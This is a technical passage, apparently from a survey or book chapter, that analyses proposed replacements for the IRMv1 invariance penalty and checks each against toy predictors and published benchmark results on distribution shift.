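The first step in finding out which failure has occurred is to estimate E_e[Y | f] for the trained predictor f on held-out data from each training environment. If the average labels at the same output differ between environments, f violates exact invariance, and the cause is the relaxation, a finite λ or sampling error. f1 fails this check, although its accuracy and its g_e look normal. In the environment with β = 0.2, the check needs about 420 examples to separate f1's output of 0.294 from the average label of 0.385 by two standard errors, but more than 4,000 at the output 0.956, where the labels average 0.946.

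Agreement between the averages is informative only if the environments share outputs. The tagged predictor is perfectly calibrated in each environment, but its outputs are ±0.929 and ±0.5 in one and ±0.846 and ±0.143 in the other, so there are no shared outputs at which to compare averages. Training a classifier to guess the environment from the input is a more direct check. If the classifier is nearly always right, there is little for the exact constraint to compare, and removing the identifying cue will help more than changing the penalty.

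When the averages agree on shared outputs, the remaining test is to try the predictor in a new environment. In the example with two spurious features, 2Z + 3T passes every check on the first two environments. In the environment with means ±(2, −1), however, when it assigns a label 95% probability, that label is correct only 79% of the time. The objective did not cause this failure, and retraining with the new environment included removes the spurious features from the linear solution. The new environment has to differ in a direction the old ones did not cover. One with means ±(3, 0) would have left the averages unchanged.

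The averages can also stay the same in the new environment while the risk rises, as with 0.3 · X2. The problem then shows in the distribution of the outputs, because more and more of them are 0. A stricter penalty or another environment of the same kind will not change which predictor is selected. Changing the selection requires environments in which X2 is less informative than X1, or a selection rule based on the worst environment one expects instead of the average over the training environments.

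## What changes to the penalty do in these examples

Since 2020, researchers have proposed several replacements for the IRMv1 penalty. Two predictors from the earlier examples are a quick test of these replacements. The first, f1, is a non-invariant predictor that uses two bits and has zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower training risk than the invariant predictor 0.8 · X1. The second, f = X2 in the linear example, copies the spurious feature and has a small but nonzero penalty. As before, the numbers use half squared error, and the risk term is the sum over the training environments unless noted otherwise.

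### Excess risk instead of a squared derivative

Khezeli and colleagues changed how the penalty measures a violation. Their method, IRMv2, uses

ρ_e = ‖G^(1/2) · (w − w_e*)‖²,

where G is again the Gram matrix of the features and w_e* is the best linear classifier in environment e. For squared error, ρ_e is exactly the excess risk over linear classifiers, and the calculations below use the corresponding excess risk for half squared error. The change addresses the second of the four replacements, because it measures how far w is from optimal by the loss this causes and not by a slope.

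The risk and the penalty now have the same units, so λ has no units. Using units ten times larger divides both terms by 100 and leaves the ranking of predictors unchanged. With a single feature, the penalty is Δ_e, the part of the excess risk that rescaling removes. For X2 it is 0.024 at s = 10 and 0.012 at s = 20, a total of 0.036. The total risk of X1 is 14 higher than that of X2, so X1 has the lower objective only when λ exceeds 14/0.036, or about 390.

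The published method needs a larger λ still, because it refits the classifier on the pooled data for every φ. The objective can be rewritten as

(1 + λ) · Σ_e R_e(f) − λ · Σ_e min_w R_e(w · f).

The second sum is the same for every multiple of f, so the best multiple is the one ERM would choose, whatever λ is. For X2, that multiple is 30/31. The two excess risks then fall to 0.0025 and 0.0013, and X1 has the lower objective only when λ is above about 3,745.

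The spurious coefficient v2, the coefficient on X2, also still declines slowly as λ grows. Repeating the earlier calculation near X1 gives a smallest possible penalty of about v2⁴/120. The minimizer then has v2 ≈ (900/λ)^(1/3), which is still 0.21 at λ = 100,000.

f1 keeps its zero penalty, since no multiple of it has a lower risk in either environment. More generally, the squared gradient and the excess risk are zero for the same w and φ whenever G is invertible. Khezeli and colleagues prove that with more environments than spurious features, and under a non-degeneracy condition, a linear representation with a nonzero invariant classifier ignores the spurious features. That theorem concerns exact zeros, so it does not separate their penalty from the squared gradient for the same classifier.

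Refitting causes a new problem when φ has several features. On the representation (X1, c · X2), least squares undoes the factor c, so the IRMv2 objective is 0.94 + 0.0068 · λ for every c ≠ 0 and jumps to 15 at c = 0. Because the objective is constant away from c = 0, gradient steps on c cannot find the invariant representation. Arjovsky and colleagues dropped their distance penalty because of the same flaw.

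The experiments gave mixed results. The table shows test errors on three small synthetic problems. The oracle is ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, first environment (squared error) | 1.52 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Linear regression, second environment (squared error) | 14.10 | 12.46 | 13.15 | 11.26 |
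| Cows and camels, second environment (error rate) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Classification with a shortcut, first environment (error rate) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Khezeli and colleagues say that only IRMv2 succeeded on the cow problem, but the oracle did no better than ERM there. Removing the spurious correlation was therefore not enough to solve the problem, and IRMv2's lower error may have another cause. On four image datasets, ERM averaged 77.0% accuracy, IRMv2 76.8% and IRMv1 75.4%. When the researchers tuned each method on the test environment of Colored MNIST with reversed colours, IRMv1 reached 63.3%, IRMv2 20.9% and ERM 12.4%.

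### Equalizing the risks

V-REx adds the variance of the risks to the total risk:

minimize Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · Var_e(R_e(f)).

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reasoned that if the risks differ little between training environments, they will also change little when the test environment moves further in the same direction. Their penalty adds a condition that f1 happens to violate, but it does not fix any of the four replacements.

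The risks of f1 are 0.151 and 0.167, while 0.8 · X1 has a risk of 0.18 in both environments. The variance for f1 is 0.000068, so 0.8 · X1 has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 610. The result extends to every function of two bits, written as before as v0 + v1 · X1 + v2 · X2 + v3 · X1 · X2. If its risks are equal in two environments, they equal

½ · (1 + v0² + v1² + v2² + v3² − 2a · v1),

which is lowest when v1 = a and the other coefficients are zero. As λ grows, V-REx therefore selects the invariant predictor at any level of label noise, with no cutoff like those of IRMv1. It gets there gradually. Among odd predictors, the minimizer is 0.75 · X1 + 0.16 · X2 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.80 · X1 + 0.05 · X2 at λ = 10,000. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models, where V-REx kept shrinking the shortcut but left some of it at any finite strength.

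A second version, MM-REx, minimizes the worst combination of the risks in which the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a most negative weight of −k, the objective is

(1 + 2k) · max_e R_e − k · Σ_e R_e.

In the two-bit problem every risk is affine in β_e, so this combination is the risk in an environment outside the training range. f1 has the higher value once k exceeds 0.77. At k = 0.77 the extrapolated environment has b = 0.423. In the earlier comparison, 0.8 · X1 had the lower risk when the correlation was below 0.423.

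The linear example reverses all of this. The causal predictor X1 has risks of 5 and 10, whereas X2 has a risk of 0.5 in both environments. The risk of a linear predictor is

½ · [s · (1 − v1 − v2)² + s · (1 − v2)² + v2²],

and it is equal at s = 10 and s = 20 only if both brackets multiplied by s are zero, which means v1 = 0 and v2 = 1. X2 is the only linear predictor with equal risks, so V-REx converges to the spurious feature as λ grows.

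This happens because the labels are noisier in the second environment. Exact invariance compares only the average label at each feature value, but equal risks also require equal noise. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate underfitting from inherent noise, and that IRM has an advantage where some environments are harder than others. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the penalty in *RMBRec* to train a recommender system that treats views, additions to a cart and purchases as separate environments. They call the variance of the risks "an efficient approximation to invariant risk minimization", but they also describe these behaviours as differing in noise, so the same warning applies.

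Unequal noise also matters in finite samples. In the three slightly perturbed two-bit environments, the risk of v · X1 varies a little because X1's error rate does. V-REx then shrinks v smoothly from 0.5, reaching 0.25 at λ ≈ 22,000. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stable features likewise degraded earlier with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192.

### Risk variance added to IRMv1

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* combines the total risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks in an objective called IRMX. Its main theoretical result is that IRMX accepts the same predictors as exact invariance in the two-bit environments for every α. The algebra confirms this for odd predictors, but the sets of accepted predictors differ when other predictors are allowed. With α = 0.1, the predictor that outputs 0.8 · X1 when X2 = 1 and 0 when X2 = −1 has zero derivative and a risk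 of 0.34 in every environment, so both penalties are zero even though it uses X2. IRMX still selects 0.8 · X1, because it has the lowest risk of all predictors with zero penalty.

In the linear example, only X1 and f = 0 have a zero derivative in both environments, and only X2 has equal risks, so no linear predictor makes both penalties zero. If both penalties have weight λ, the objective is 15 + 6.25 · λ for X1 and 1 + 2 · λ for X2, so X2 has the lower objective at every λ. With different weights, X1 has the lower objective only if the weight on the IRMv1 penalty exceeds 7 plus about 3.1 times the weight on the variance.

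The paper notes that a third term makes the weights harder to tune and proposes an optimizer that adjusts them during training. It reports high accuracy for IRMv1 with this optimizer on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. A matching rule for choosing among trained models improved accuracy by up to 10% on three datasets.

### More conditions on the dummy classifier

The change that addresses the cause of f1's zero penalty is to let the dummy classifier do more than multiply. Replace w · f by f + u · h(f) for some function h. The derivative of the risk with respect to u, at u = 0, is

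E_e[(f − Y) · h(f)].

IRMv1 uses h(z) = z. Adding h(z) = z³ gives a second condition, E_e[(f − Y) · f³] = 0. The outputs of an odd predictor of two bits have at most two absolute values. If these are different and nonzero, the two conditions together force the predictor to be calibrated, meaning that each output equals the average label among the inputs that receive it, in each environment. f1 is not calibrated, and the new expectation for f1 is 0.0057 at β = 0.2 and 0.0150 at β = 0.25. Adding the square of this expectation to the objective, with the same λ as the IRMv1 penalty, gives 0.8 · X1 a lower objective than f1 once λ exceeds about 160.

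A predictor with k distinct outputs needs k conditions per environment to guarantee calibration, for example h(z) = 1, z, z², ..., z^(k−1). A general function of two bits needs four. A network with continuous outputs needs infinitely many, so any fixed list leaves some miscalibrated predictors undetected. A kernel k(z, z'), which measures how close two outputs are, can test all the conditions at once through

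E_e[(f − Y) · (f' − Y') · k(f, f')],

where f' and Y' come from an independent second example. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, this is zero only for a calibrated predictor.

Calibration penalties use the same idea. Wald and colleagues found that tuning models for calibration in several domains improved their performance on unseen domains, and that calibration on validation data from the training domains helped them choose between models. They proved that such models contain no spurious correlations only for linear models with unlimited data, and they present the proof more as motivation for the method than as a full justification.

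Higher powers make the units problem worse. For X2 in the linear example, the cubic expectation is 63 at s = 10 and 123 at s = 20. Its square dominates the objective, and X1 has the lower objective for any λ above 0.0007. In units ten times larger, that threshold rises to about 360.

Measuring the extra conditions by excess risk avoids this. If the classifier may use both f and f³, its excess risk on f1 is the full 0.0011 and 0.0066 from the earlier section, and 0.8 · X1 has the lower objective when λ is above 5.4, whatever the units. Within one environment, the average label is a linear function of X2, so adding f³ doesn't reduce the risk for X2, and its excess risk stays at 0.024 and 0.012.

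### Total variation and absolute values

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, interpret the IRMv1 penalty through a tool from image processing. The total variation of a function adds up the size of its gradient over its domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images, because a small total variation favours flat regions separated by sharp edges. IRMv1 squares the gradient before adding it up, which Lai and Wang call the ℓ2 version. They propose an ℓ1 version that averages absolute values and squares the result:

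ℓ2: mean over e of g_e²

ℓ1: (mean over e of |g_e|)²

They argue that the ℓ1 version allows a wider class of losses and networks, and that it produces a risk that stays constant over groups of environments. They also prove that λ must vary with the representation if the objective is to equal the worst-case risk over all environments. In their experiments, the method was competitive on several benchmarks.

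The ℓ1 penalty is zero for exactly the same predictors as the ℓ2 penalty, so f1 still has zero penalty. For X2, g_e is 1 in both environments, so both penalties equal 1. The penalties also agree for any predictor that minimizes the pooled risk over two environments, because its two derivatives have the same size and opposite signs. When the derivatives differ in size across environments, the ℓ1 penalty is smaller. For example, if one environment out of ten has a nonzero derivative g, the ℓ2 penalty is g²/10 and the ℓ1 penalty is g²/100.

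### Extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* applies the idea behind REx to the penalty itself, to compensate for training environments that are too similar. The penalty in one environment is the average of the squared per-example derivatives, J_e = E_e[ψ²] with ψ = f · (f − Y), and the two versions are

mm-IRMv1: (1 + k · m) · max_e J_e − k · Σ_e J_e

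v-IRMv1: Σ_e J_e + γ · Var_e(J_e),

where m is the number of environments and k and γ set the strength of the extrapolation.

Because J_e includes the variance of ψ, it also penalizes noisy labels, and in both test examples it is larger for the right predictor:

| Predictor | J_e, first environment | J_e, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 · X1 (two bits, invariant) | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| f1 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
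| X1 (linear example, invariant) | 100 | 400 |
| X2 | 23 | 43 |

Extrapolation can correct this for f1, whose J_e differs between environments, but only if k exceeds 6.5 or γ exceeds about 3,000. In the linear example, extrapolation makes the problem worse because J_e varies more for X1 than for X2. A large λ doesn't work either, because the null predictor has J_e = 0 and, once λ exceeds 2.8, a lower mm-IRMv1 objective than 0.8 · X1.

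The published experiments were nevertheless favourable. In the earlier regression with five causes and five effects, where the label noise is the same in every environment, the modified penalties reduced the errors on the causes' coefficients:

| Training environments | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| e = 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| e = 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

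For the most similar pair, even the best method did no better than a model that ignores the causes. In the ResNet-18 experiments, average accuracy over the four image datasets was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. Average calibration error was 16.4 for IRMv1, 16.1 for v-IRMv1 and 15.2 for mm-IRMv1. The paper attributes the weaker accuracy of mm-IRMv1 in large networks to the maximum in its formula, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training.

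### Matching gradients and Hessians

Some methods require the derivatives to agree across environments instead of requiring them to be zero. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, do this for the gradient and for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both taken with respect to the classifier. The objective of their algorithm, CMA, is the average over environments of

R_e + λ_g · ‖∇R_e − mean gradient‖² + λ_H · ‖H_e − mean Hessian‖².

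For a classifier that is a single number, the gradient is g_e and the Hessian is E_e[f²].

The gradient term alone is weaker than the IRMv1 penalty. X2 has g_e = 1 in both environments, so its derivatives match. As λ_g grows with λ_H = 0, the selected linear predictor approaches about 0.07 · X1 + 0.96 · X2, which is almost a copy of the spurious feature X2.

The Hessian term penalizes f1 because its mean squared output differs between the environments, at 0.698 in one and 0.665 in the other. In the two-bit problem, any predictor with g_e = 0 has risk ½ · (1 − E_e[f²]), so matching Hessians is equivalent to matching risks for these predictors. The invariant predictor has a mean squared output of 0.64 in both environments, and its objective is lower than f1's once λ_H exceeds about 77.

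In the linear example, the Hessian term depends on the size of the inputs. The mean squared output in the two environments is 10 and 20 for X1, and 21 and 41 for X2. X1 therefore has a lower objective than X2 when λ_H exceeds 0.09, but above 0.3 the null predictor, f = 0, has a lower objective than X1. If the gradients and the Hessians both have to match exactly, only the null predictor qualifies among linear predictors.

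Chen and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the risk in a new domain, assuming that domain is a mixture of the training domains. The bound does not apply to the failures of f1 and X2, which occur in domains that are not such mixtures, at β = 0.9 and when an intervention sets X2 to one million.

Their experiments compare CMA with ERM and two other matching methods, but not with IRMv1. On five image datasets, with settings tuned on the test domain, CMA averaged 71.5% accuracy, Fishr, which matches an approximate Hessian, 71.2%, and ERM 69.2%. On Colored MNIST, they scored 62.5%, 62.0% and 54.5%. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on fixed features processed to remove spurious directions. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.2% on a dataset of bird photographs and from 72.2% to 74.2% on one of celebrity faces. They state that they do not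 aim to surpass existing algorithms. CMA's practical gain is speed. It computes the derivatives by formula and took 0.07 seconds per step on Colored MNIST, while an earlier method that estimates the full Hessian by sampling took 4.2 seconds.

### Perfect fits and rare inputs

None of these changes helps against a predictor that is right on every training point with a large margin under the logistic loss. If the margin is the same on every point, the risks and their first and second derivatives agree across environments, and all approach zero as the margin grows. Such a predictor is also almost perfectly calibrated on the training data. The published form of IRMv2 covers only squared error. If its excess-risk penalty were used with the logistic loss, the whole risk would count as excess, and the objective would be (1 + λ) times the risk. At λ = 100,000, a margin of 10 would then add 4.5 per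 environment, compared with 0.02 under IRMv1. Training could still shrink the penalty toward zero by raising the margin.

The per-example penalty J_e is very sensitive to errors. If one label in a thousand contradicts a predictor with outputs of ±10, J_e is about 0.1, over a thousand times the squared average derivative. This sensitivity does not help once a network has memorized the contradicting labels.

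Most of these penalties, like the IRMv1 penalty, are proportional to p² when a predictor uses colour only on marked images that make up a small fraction p of the data, so they share its weakness. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the alternatives to IRM suggested by 2020 fail in settings similar to theirs. Khezeli and colleagues show that the Gram matrix is badly conditioned in Rosenfeld's construction when the IRMv1 penalty is small, but they do not prove that their own penalty stays large there.

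For the marked images, the effect depends on the representation φ. If φ keeps the marked inputs' features separate, a linear classifier can re-optimize them without affecting the rest, and the excess risk is 0.0115 · p. Any λ above 27 is then enough, however small p is. But φ is also learned during training, and if the network merges everything into a single feature, the penalty is again of order p².

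The table gives the range of λ for which the wrong predictor has a lower objective than the invariant one. Where there are two penalties, they have equal weights. The range for the marked images assumes that p is small. "Untested" marks cells with no supporting calculation or experiment.

| Penalty | f1 | X2 in the linear example | Logistic predictor that is right on every training point | Colour used on a fraction p of inputs |
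|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | every λ | λ < 7 | near zero | λ < 87/p |
| Excess risk (IRMv2), one feature | every λ | λ < 390, or 3,745 with refitting | not defined for this loss | λ < 44/p |
| V-REx | λ < 610 | every λ | near zero | λ < 120/p |
| IRMv1 and V-REx | λ < 610 | every λ | near zero | λ < 51/p |
| IRMv1 and the cubic condition | λ < 160 | λ < 0.0007, depending on units | near zero | λ < 70/p |
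| Calibration objective of Wald and colleagues | nonzero penalty, range untested | untested | untested | untested |
| ℓ1 total variation | every λ | λ < 7 | near zero | λ < 87/p |
| mm-IRMv1 with k = 1 | every λ | every λ | near zero | λ < 4.3, but f = 0 is lower than both above 1.3 |
| Gradient and Hessian matching | λ_H < 77 | λ_H < 0.09, but f = 0 is lower than X1 above 0.3 | near zero | λ < 75/p |
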